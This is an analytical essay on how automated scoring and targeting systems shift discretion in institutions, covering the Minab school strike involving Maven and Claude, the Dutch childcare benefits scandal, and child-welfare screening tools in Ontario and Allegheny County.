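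Figures on overrides would help show how much the human review checked. If analysts rejected one name in ten, they were probably catching many of the errors that the army's own test had predicted, but if they rejected almost none, B. was accurate in describing himself as a stamp. i24NEWS reported that, as of 7 December 2026, the IDF had not said how often officers overrode its AI tools' recommendations.

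## The Minab school strike: who could have stopped it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. According to reports, an analyst had worked out that the building was a school but could not stop the strike, and senior commanders approved it despite warnings that their intelligence was old. This is nearly the opposite of what was reported in Gaza, where relatively junior officers reportedly added names to the target lists themselves.

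The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), it became a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers from the base, and others came from local families. When staff learned bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, but between 170 and 264 pupils were still there when the missiles hit, according to Just Security.

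Airwars (2026) reports that munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In March, officials told reporters that a preliminary American inquiry had found a targeting mistake during an attack on the base. The government has said much less in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), told a House committee in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", and described the site as a school "that is an active IRGC base". President Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

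Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, an early CNN report, gave 182. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 and Michigan Public (2026) at least 165. Iranian state media settled on 168. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including an unborn child, after an investigation that needed DNA tests to identify many of the bodies. After months of checking names and relatives, Airwars put the toll at 157 to 168, including at least 123 children, all aged 13 or younger.

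A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is probably the best single figure, though the mission may have drawn on some of the same names as Airwars. Iran clearly used the dead for propaganda, but its prosecutor revised the number down, so the official toll is less likely to be invented.

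### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose what to attack. It began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone and reconnaissance images automatically, according to Heise Online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. By the Iran war it also took in intercepted communications and more than 150 other feeds. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that it produced over 1,000 strike options on the first day. Senior officials said that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

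Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, worked with Maven. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two descriptions may refer to the same output. An officer with a quota might treat a point of interest as a target, rather than investigating it as they would with plenty of time.

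Neither program launches missiles. Cooper said in a video statement quoted by Newswav that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

Maven's known weakness at identifying objects has little to do with Minab. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures that Air Force Times cites. The sky over Minab was clear that morning, and even a perfect image classifier could have recognised a two-storey building without showing that the IRGC no longer used it.

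According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These accounts can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If the military's records still listed the building as part of the base, Maven could have recommended it without malfunctioning, and a human analyst using the same records could have done the same.

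Maven may still have made the mistake more likely. An old record does no harm until someone acts on it, and software that turns records into a thousand proposals a day gives people far more to check. Heise Online relays a similar account, which attributes the strike to an outdated database entry and a highly accelerated process without enough human review. If that account is right, the commanders were in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

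### The analyst who knew

A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, in about 2019. The discovery did not reach enough intelligence and military staff, and the people who developed targets did not know about it. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the two central failures were the missed note and systems that did not communicate with each other.

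The analyst controlled only the data entered and apparently used that control correctly, but the note never reached the records that other people used to build the target list. The analyst was informed, but no superior was listening, so the analyst had neither formal nor real authority. If such a note had automatically suspended the site as a target until someone resolved it, a junior employee could have stopped the strike seven years in advance without having the power to order one.

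The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in late 2022 at Congress's direction, was updating the lists when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth slashed its size. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

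That goes further than the evidence, because Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he worked there. The school may therefore have been missing from it for years before Hegseth arrived. With its full staff, the office might have added the school before February 2026, or it might have spent the year working on hospitals in another country. The cuts, which were decided at the very top, removed a chance to catch the mistake.

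### What a second look would have found

Officers at CENTCOM produced the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. Airwars quotes their account from The New York Times.

Better information was readily available. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes satellite images of the site. Images from 2013 show the school and the base on the same grounds. By 2016 there is a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, and images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard. Reuters, which Airwars also quotes, found coloured walls visible from above as early as 2018, playground markings, an entry in a local business directory and a school website with dozens of photos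 of the children. An analyst who opened a recent image and searched for the name of the place would very probably have found the school.

According to Yuan, analysts and officers were short of time because Pentagon leaders kept pressing their subordinates for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. They updated the most urgent records first, including those for missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. They did not update the records for many lower-priority targets, and some of those records were ten years old. Xinhua is a rival government's news agency and its summary is second-hand, but the summary agrees with the English-language summaries of CNN's report where they overlap.

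The people who set the order of this queue used discretion, under much the same demand for targets as the officers in Gaza. But they were sensible to put missile launchers ahead of the naval base, because a launcher may move within hours. Leaving the base until later could hurt the school only if somebody approved an attack on the base before its turn came.

### Warnings set aside

According to CNN, senior commanders did this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again. The warnings were that the intelligence on targets in Iran dated back years and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. Yuan adds that they appeared in both of the military's target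 databases, the older MIDB and a system called MARS.

Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reprints CNN's follow-up story of 16 July. Two of the story's sources say commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The commanders then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school.

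The commanders have some defense. According to the reports, the warnings covered Iranian targets in general, and nobody has reported that a commander saw the word "school". If most records in a database carry the same warning, it gives little information about any one of them, and people who see it all day stop reading it. The commanders may even have been right to expect no problem with each target taken alone.

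The trouble is that they were approving targets in bulk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders approve 500 sites with old records, and that one site in 100 has since become a school, a clinic or a home. Each approval is 99% likely to be correct, but they should expect five wrong targets, and the chance of making no mistake at all (if the errors are independent) is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. A warning that looks fussy on any one record is close to a guarantee of disaster across the whole list.

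If a second look takes an hour, 42 desks staffed around the clock can check 1,000 targets in a day. If it takes ten hours, they need about ten days, and a general who expects to lose surprise or aircraft in that time has a real objection. But by Yuan's account, the unchecked targets were largely the least important ones, so the commanders could have attacked the launchers on the first day and held back the old, fixed sites until someone had looked at them. The United States went on to hit more than 2,000 targets in six days. If it had left a base in Minab for the second week, the Guards might have moved people and equipment out, but it is hard to see what else it would have lost.

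This fits badly with the idea that automation hands the weighty choices to junior staff. The commanders had formal authority over the strike. They also had real authority, since they could hold back a target without knowing anything about Minab or having access to any software setting. Unlike the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, they had an explicit notice in the databases that the information was unreliable, and they went ahead anyway. Junior staff affected what the commanders saw, but the decisive step was the commanders' override of that warning.

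The case for this reading still rests on a handful of anonymous sources. The reports do not name the commanders or give their ranks, and "senior" could mean a colonel running a targeting cell or a four-star admiral. The military official who spoke to the Associated Press put more weight on shortfalls in the system for analysing and reviewing targets, an explanation that also suits an organisation that would prefer not to blame its commanders. The two explanations are compatible, because the lost note explains why the record was wrong and the warnings gave commanders reason to suspect that it might be.

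What they knew also matters legally, because an honest mistake is not automatically a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission went further and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### Is a human decision enough?

Much of the American debate has been about whether a person or a machine makes the final choice. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI only helps people with the steps leading to a strike or controls those steps itself. David Petraeus, another retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab.

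Petraeus is very likely right, but the school was still destroyed. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for human judgement over the use of force, but a commander can satisfy a requirement for human approval by approving a list without reading the warnings on it. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

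Commanders value these systems mainly for their speed. Cooper said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If software cuts the time to propose a target from a day to a few seconds, and checking the target still takes an hour, checking becomes the slowest step. Commanders who want more strikes will then be tempted to skip the check, even if the software never makes a mistake.

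### The unpublished investigation

The military opened a formal investigation in March. Michigan Public reported that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Cooper assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM, whose findings reached CENTCOM in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a summary of CNN's 16 July story. Yet Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was still in progress and nearing its end. An official told CNN that the causes needed further examination because the layers of mistakes went back years, which may explain why the investigation was still open.

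Bringing in an outside general made the fact-finding more independent. It did less to make publication independent, because CENTCOM, whose officers had prepared the coordinates, was reviewing the findings in July. Hegseth said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". It was still unpublished on 23 October, almost eight months after the strike. In 2021, by comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

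A separate intelligence review had not started by early July. After a strike, the military first establishes whether it hit and damaged the intended target, and it did this for Minab within a week. Analysts, usually from the DIA, then review all the available intelligence to work out what happened and why. CNN's sources said the military almost always does this immediately after a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered the review for Minab.

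The sources disagree about the reason. One said that the DIA could not work on the case while the independent investigation was under way. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House and Hegseth were angry with the agency's leadership, and its director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The first explanation is ordinary and may be the only reason, but analysts who remember what happened to Kruse have little reason to volunteer for another awkward review.

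The delay may also have done practical harm. CENTCOM reportedly restricted the interviews to a few officers, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used what the investigators had learned. Any other target with a ten-year-old record could have had the same problem.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon planned to expand Maven. Heise Online describes an internal memo that would make it a "Program of Record", which secures long-term funding and use across the armed forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a proposal for a repository of incidents involving military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Minab might not count as any of these, because by CNN's account the databases displayed the correct warning and commanders chose to ignore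 it.

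## Dutch childcare benefits: fraud lists filled in by tax officials

The analyst's correction about the school in Minab never reached the people who chose targets. The Dutch tax administration had a similar problem with a register of suspected fraudsters, which by 2020 covered at least 244,273 people. When an investigation cleared someone, staff often did not record the result in the register, so the suspicion remained. The register was part of a campaign against fraud in the 2010s, during which the administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

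Since 2005 the state has paid part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and a third for high-income families. Parents must pay the rest, known as their "own contribution". The tax administration's benefits division pays the benefit in advance, works out the final amount later and asks for any overpayment back.

In spring 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax administration, visited the benefits division with two top officials and told its staff that the three of them wanted to be tougher on fraud. He also warned parliament that stricter checks could affect honest people, for example by delaying their payments.

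### All or nothing

Many honest people suffered far more than a delay, mainly because of a rule that predated the Bulgarian affair. Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a lower-house committee that questioned ministers and top officials under oath, describes how the benefits division reclaimed a whole year's benefit over irregularities such as a missing signature or parents not having paid their full share of the childcare costs.

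For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €10,000 receives €9,600 and must pay €400 itself. If it pays only €300, it must repay the state the full €9,600, which it has normally already spent on childcare.

The law did not require this. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because the division had to process huge numbers of payments mechanically and exceptions would slow it down, and parliament accepted this. In 2009 the division asked the state's lawyer whether it could set the benefit at zero when parents had paid no contribution. He advised that it could set a lower amount and should assess each case individually, and he called the strict reading merely arguable. The division chose the strict reading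 anyway, and the Council of State upheld it. The division then applied it to paperwork errors as well, and the judges again did not object.

Weekers at first wanted parents in one case to pay only the missing contribution. After a court ruling in December 2012, his officials told him that the law left no alternative to a full reclaim, and he gave in. Two years later, tax officials proposed collecting only the contribution. His successor, Eric Wiebes, agreed and was ready to raise the proposal with the social affairs minister if officials could not settle the matter themselves. They did not, and Wiebes forgot to raise it. The government did not end full reclaims until December 2019. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, the committee's chair, Van Dam (2020), said that ministers and top officials had had several chances since 2005 to choose differently.

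The documents do not show exactly who chose the strict reading in 2009, but it was probably someone more senior than a caseworker, because caseworkers do not commission advice from the state's lawyer or take test cases to the highest court. By 2013, an official who found a missing signature had almost no legal room to reclaim less than the full benefit.

### A score without reasons

In 2013 the benefits division began to use a risk-classification model to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Developers trained it on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen indicators and added up the points. The division automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. Payments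 to the selected families stopped at once, before the review.

The official could ask for more evidence and label the applicant a fraudster, however small the error, but did not learn why the score was high. A reviewer who knows the problem is an unusual number of childcare hours can check the hours and close the file. Otherwise, the reviewer has to look for anything that might be wrong.

In a 2013 proposal for a project on childminder agencies, officials wrote that the contracts or timesheets of most agencies and parents contained something that didn't add up. If that was true, a strict reviewer would have found fault with most files picked at random. In that case, the score came close to deciding the result, even though an official had formal authority over it. A high rate of confirmed errors would also have been weak evidence that the model was good at finding fraud.

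Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, argue that automation redirects officials' discretion rather than removing it, with officials handling the exceptions while designers optimise the routine work. They also cite research suggesting that officials may decide according to what they expect their superiors or the system to confirm. Both points fit the situation of a reviewer who receives a suspicious file without an explanation, but neither is direct evidence of what Dutch reviewers thought.

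One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. If two applications are identical except for citizenship, and the indicator carries points, the applicant without Dutch citizenship gets the higher score. This makes it hard to accept what the government told Amnesty International, that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had discriminated against non-Dutch applicants in this way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Reviewers could not correct for this because they did not see the indicators.

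Officials also knowingly selected people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, at most 2.5% of whom had been under suspicion.

### Half a million entries

Staff could manually flag people as suspect in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility"), an internal database that the tax administration used from November 2013 to February 2020. It grew out of a logbook developed by the Rotterdam-area tax office from 2002. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted 542,284 entries in a copy of the database it obtained for its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). About 87% concerned taxes and only 10% benefits, so the number of people in the register is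 a poor guide to how many families lost childcare benefit.

Staff made the entries in three divisions: private individuals, small and medium-sized businesses, and benefits. The evidence ranged from court judgments to anonymous tips. The two tax divisions entered practically every tip from outside. An employee told the authority that jealousy could play a part in these tips, and that nine times out of ten staff did not believe a report about, say, a neighbour's big car. Staff still recorded such reports. The benefits division entered only the tips it thought worth investigating, about one in ten.

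The division for private individuals also uploaded in bulk tax returns that selection rules had flagged, and the upload ticked a box marked "fraud" by default. An employee said that staff ended up correcting about 80% of these returns, but admitted that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. Staff had left the box ticked partly because they assumed nothing would happen with it. At that rate, about 200 people in a batch of 1,000 were marked for fraud even though their returns needed no correction. Nobody counted how many of the other 800 had made an honest mistake, so the share of correct fraud marks is unknown. Staff at the benefits division ticked the same box when a report looked clearly fraudulent, before they had finished investigating it.

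Officials elsewhere consulted FSV when they assessed returns, benefits and debts, and in some cases the administration automatically refused a payment plan because the person was listed. Some users could see only that someone was in the register, not why. When staff added an entry, the system displayed how many times that person already appeared. According to an internal privacy assessment, this was because one tip counted for nothing, but two could be a reason to investigate. Yet two entries did not necessarily mean two suspicions, because staff also used FSV to log routine requests for information from other public bodies, such as a municipality checking on a welfare recipient, and entered about 1,500 victims of fraud.

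Mistakes were hard to remove. The tax divisions generally did not record the outcome of an investigation, although the benefits division did. FSV had no function for erasing entries. Senior users could hide them, and did so about 4,000 times in almost seven years, mostly for duplicates and incomplete entries. People usually didn't know they were listed, so they couldn't object.

By May 2019 more than 5,000 employees had access, and the administration then cut that number to about 1,300 because the rest did not need access for their work. The system kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported an entry. Employees told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) that they could export 20,000 to 30,000 entries at a time to Excel before the system crashed, and that there were no agreements about exports and no checks afterwards.

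The leadership hardly seems to have discussed FSV. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no mention of it in the minutes of the team that managed the fight against fraud, and only one passage in those of the business division, which owned the system. A regional office's logbook had become a national blacklist, and no senior official appears to have decided what evidence was needed to add someone to it. In 2013 the administration also used FSV data to fill the new risk model for benefits, so staff entries affected the model's scores.

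### Intent or gross negligence

A family that could not repay its debt could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax administration then set a monthly amount the family could afford and stopped pursuing the remainder after two years, though it could deduct money from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. Officials refused a plan if they thought the debt was due to intent or gross negligence. The family then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if it fell behind, the administration could seize its car or force the sale of its home.

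The family that owed €9,600 would pay instalments of €400 a month. If it could afford only €50 a month, a personal plan would have cost it €1,200 over two years, plus any later deductions. The label could therefore cost the family up to €8,400.

Officials needed very little evidence to find intent or gross negligence. According to 2019 notes to the state secretary, a common reason for this finding was that parents had reported the end of childcare late. The notes also stated that officials had previously rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal payment plan on these grounds, often without a second assessor.

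In other cases, no official assessed the family's intent. Amnesty International reports that the label applied by default to anyone whom officials had already marked as a fraudster and who had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. The tax administration used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests faster. Most families would have exceeded it under the all-or-nothing rule. Even a high-income family with €10,000 in childcare costs had received about €3,300 in benefits, so a missing signature could create a debt large enough to count as proof of bad faith.

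### Earning back €25 million

After the Bulgarian affair, the finance ministry gave the benefits division €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned the money back every year by paying out less in unjustified benefits. The division's management used this amount to guide its decisions until 2019. Weekers testified that he knew about this business case but not that managers were using it to guide decisions. A committee of ministers chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte confirmed that new measures against fraud needed a business case.

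It is reasonable to ask whether a control programme is worth its cost, but this division also decided what counted as an unjustified benefit. For the family with the €400 contribution, the proportional approach would have brought in at most €400, while the all-or-nothing rule brought in €9,600. If the whole €25 million had to come from such cases, the division would have needed 62,500 families under the proportional approach and about 2,600 under the all-or-nothing rule. A full reclaim from a low-income family also yielded almost three times as much as one from a high-income family with the same childcare costs.

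As with other activity metrics, wrong decisions could count towards the target. If the division wrongly stopped a benefit, the money presumably counted as a saving until the parents won their objection, and objections took a very long time. Amnesty International concludes that the target created a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

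The target's effect on which cases officials chose is less certain. The parliamentary report shows that managers used the amount reclaimed to direct the work, but it does not show that caseworkers had quotas or picked families by the size of their benefit. More likely, the target led officials to use methods that reclaimed large sums with little work, such as investigating a childcare provider and then stopping the benefits of all its customers.

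In the best-known of these cases, CAF 11, named after the anti-fraud team involved, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The tax administration's top officials discussed such group actions as "80% wrong, 20% right", without data to support the ratio. Even if it was correct, they should have expected about 46 of the 232 families to be innocent. The division pursued the parents even though investigators had already concluded that the provider had not committed fraud. The director-general, Peter Veld, testified that he had accepted the approach on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. People could hardly do so, because the letters were unclear and the review of objections was slow and not independent of the official who had made the first decision.

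### Which choices were junior

The Tweede Kamer committee blamed parliament, the ministries and the courts as well as the tax administration. Its findings can't establish how much junior staff decided, because parliament had told it to examine ministers and top officials, and not lower-ranking officials. The data protection authority looked more closely at the work of ordinary staff, but it mostly studied FSV, which was largely a tax register.

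| Step | Who made the choice | Evidence needed | Check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | Developers, using past decisions | Points on several dozen indicators | Reviewer who got no reasons | Payments stopped |
| Fraud mark in FSV | Staff in three divisions | Sometimes only a tip or a selection rule | Often none before entry | Closer scrutiny, sometimes no payment plan |
| Intent or gross negligence | Officials, or a fixed amount | Late notice, or the size of the debt | Often no second assessor | Full repayment in 24 instalments |
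| Reclaim of the whole benefit | The benefits division, as policy | Any irregularity | Courts, which upheld it until 2019 | Debt for the full year |

FSV is quite a good example of decisions moving down to junior staff. Employees chose what to enter, left a damaging box ticked and failed to record that people were innocent, and nobody senior seems to have set a standard of evidence. Elsewhere, some officials used their discretion with open prejudice. Amnesty International reports that civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The anti-fraud team's weekly reports show that handlers thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith.

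But the worst of the damage depended on choices made higher up. The family in the example would have owed at most €400 if the division had reclaimed only what parents had failed to pay, even with all the same staff mistakes. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a selected family with a missing signature would have owed €9,600 even if staff had kept a perfect register. Careful staff could have helped that family a great deal by giving it a personal payment plan, but they could not have cancelled the debt. The case is closer to the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis described than to an office run by its clerks.

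Leaders also affected how staff used their discretion. Rutte acknowledged that his committee's emphasis on a tough approach may have made people feel they could cross lines, though he didn't consider that a justification. Staff who wanted to be lenient had little success. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry told their minister that reclaiming the full benefit was a very heavy penalty for parents who had not known the rules. In March 2017, the benefits division's technical coordinator wrote a memo to its management about the mistakes in CAF 11 and argued for compensation. Nobody told Wiebes about the memo, and that September he told parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm. He later called this answer idiotic.

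### Compensation and reform

The cabinet's response to the parliamentary report, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), included a decree on fixed-sum compensation of at least €30,000 for parents whom the administration had wrongly accused. According to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021 and 19,000 had received the money. Those payments came to at least €570 million, nearly 23 times what the benefits division had been trying to earn back each year. About 70,000 children were also due compensation. Amnesty objected that the fixed sum offered no redress for discrimination, and some parents faced a wait of years.

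In April 2022, the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million over FSV in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). A government letter to the Tweede Kamer quotes the authority's judgment that the tax administration, the ministry's top officials and the minister had all been negligent for years. The largest part of the fine, €1 million, was for running the register without a legal basis. The letter also lists €750,000 for inaccurate data, a violation that covers much of what staff did with the tick box. The authority held the minister responsible for this too, because the minister had formal authority over the data.

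Old suspicions could still affect new assessments after FSV was switched off. In July 2022, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2022) reviewed the plans for handling fraud reports without FSV and found the safeguards still insufficient. It warned that incorrect or discriminatory information in the administration's other systems could influence those assessments. By May 2023, the government had accepted that the administration should never have used FSV (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023).

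A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in 2024, and the Tweede Kamer debated it in *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*. Its recommendations built on reforms already under way. But the inquiry committee told the Tweede Kamer that it had looked at these reforms only in outline and had not demanded documents, because they fell outside the period it was investigating. The report is therefore not evidence that officials now record, check and correct suspicions any better than they did in FSV.

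## Caseworkers and care reviewers who work with a score

The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits received files marked as suspicious without being told why, and a strict reading of the law determined most of what happened next. Caseworkers in other systems have had more discretion, either because they themselves entered the facts or because they could disagree with a score. How they used that discretion depended a good deal on how much trouble disagreeing caused them.

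### Entering data to get the right answer

In November 2014, the Canadian province of Ontario gave caseworkers in its welfare programme, Ontario Works, new software called the Social Assistance Management System (SAMS). It uses the facts they enter to work out whether an applicant qualifies and for how much. In *Displacement as Regulation*, the legal scholar Jennifer Raso (2017) found that caseworkers using such tools had learned to enter data so that the software produced the decision they thought right, without managers or auditors seeing them do it.

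Suppose a woman rents a room in a man's flat, and the two often eat together. If the caseworker enters "couple", the software counts the man's wages and rejects her claim. If the caseworker enters "flatmates", she gets 700 dollars a month. No rule can list how many shared meals make a couple, so the caseworker has discretion. But if the two are plainly a couple under the rules, a caseworker who enters "flatmates" breaks the rules, even if the man gives her nothing to live on. The record looks the same whether the caseworker used discretion or broke the rules.

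Neither entry counts as an override, because the final decision matches the software's output. An auditor who reran the calculation would get the same 700 dollars and would have to visit the flat to find anything wrong.

Caseworkers have good reasons to do this. They have met the applicant and may know things the software has no field for. SAMS also had serious faults after its launch, so a workaround could be the only way to pay someone the right amount.

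The same skill can be used against an applicant. A caseworker who distrusts the woman can enter "couple", and the woman will get a refusal that seems to come from a calculation. She can appeal only if she knows which entry to dispute. A colleague at the next desk may decide an identical case differently. The ministry will see no reason in its figures to change a rule that its own staff think is cruel, because on paper the rule works. If an auditor finds out, the caseworker will be at fault for putting a false fact in a government file, not the person who wrote the rule.

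Raso's study is qualitative, so it is evidence that the practice exists, but not of how common it is or whom it tends to favour. It fits the prediction that discretion moves to whoever controls the inputs. The practice also takes effort. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at an American child welfare agency, where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms. When the tools disrupted decisions, the caseworkers did extra "repair work" under the same time pressure as before.

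### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child protection hotline. A call screener takes a report from someone such as a teacher, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool adds a score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of items in the county's records. One model estimates how likely a child is to end up in care outside the home, and another how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score from either model for any child in the case.

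If the score for placement in care was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that staff should investigate unless a supervisor approved leaving the family alone. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the label as a default rather than a requirement. Staff followed it 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018.

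For a long time, some scores were wrong because a fault in the tool's database queries made some counts and yes-or-no items in a family's history come back as zero. Most scores were still correct or close, and the wrong ones were usually too low. It would be unethical to give hotline staff false scores as an experiment, so the fault offered a rare chance to find out whether people follow a wrong score in real cases.

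De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. They left out cases that the law required staff to investigate. If staff had followed the tool, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right.

| Referrals after the tool's launch | Share investigated |
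|---|---|
| All | about 45% |
| Flag shown | 66% |
| Flag shown by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | almost 60% |

In the last two rows, screeners saw similar numbers for both groups, yet they investigated the families with understated scores about twice as often. Among families who should have had the flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

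Staff were less successful at ignoring false alarms. They investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with about 45% of families overall. Part of that gap may be justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 is still riskier than most. But the flag itself may also have influenced staff, because they needed approval to drop a flagged case but not to investigate it.

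The staff did take some account of the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the families it would have flagged if its data had been correct, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of families they investigated barely changed, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could.

The comparison is limited because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. What happened after the investigations gives some independent evidence that the screeners had picked out families who needed help, and not just matched a score they couldn't see. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency went on to provide services to more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, and to 15% of the others.

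De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still hear the call and look at the original records, where the figures were correct. They also suspect that experience mattered, since the staff had learned the job without a score. If so, an office with high turnover could lose that safeguard as experienced staff leave.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this using records of 76 Allegheny screeners. Eleven were regular staff who had started before the tool was introduced, 16 were regular staff who started afterwards, and the rest were temporary or occasional. The newer staff's decisions followed the score more closely than the veterans', and the veterans investigated more families at every score. But there was no sign that the veterans were better at compensating for the fault.

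This is moderately reassuring, though with 11 veterans and 16 newer staff, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured agreement with the score rather than decision quality, so it can't show whether the newer staff trusted the score too much or the veterans too little.

The fault lasted until February 2019. Until then, the screeners corrected one case after another without anyone realizing that the tool was broken. The county might have found the problem sooner if someone had counted how often staff investigated families with low scores and asked the staff why.

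### Betting on the number

The county deliberately told its screeners little about how the tool worked. The tool's designers and county administrators worried that staff who understood the inputs would alter them to get the score they wanted, as caseworkers in Ontario did. That worry was reasonable, but keeping screeners uninformed also had drawbacks.

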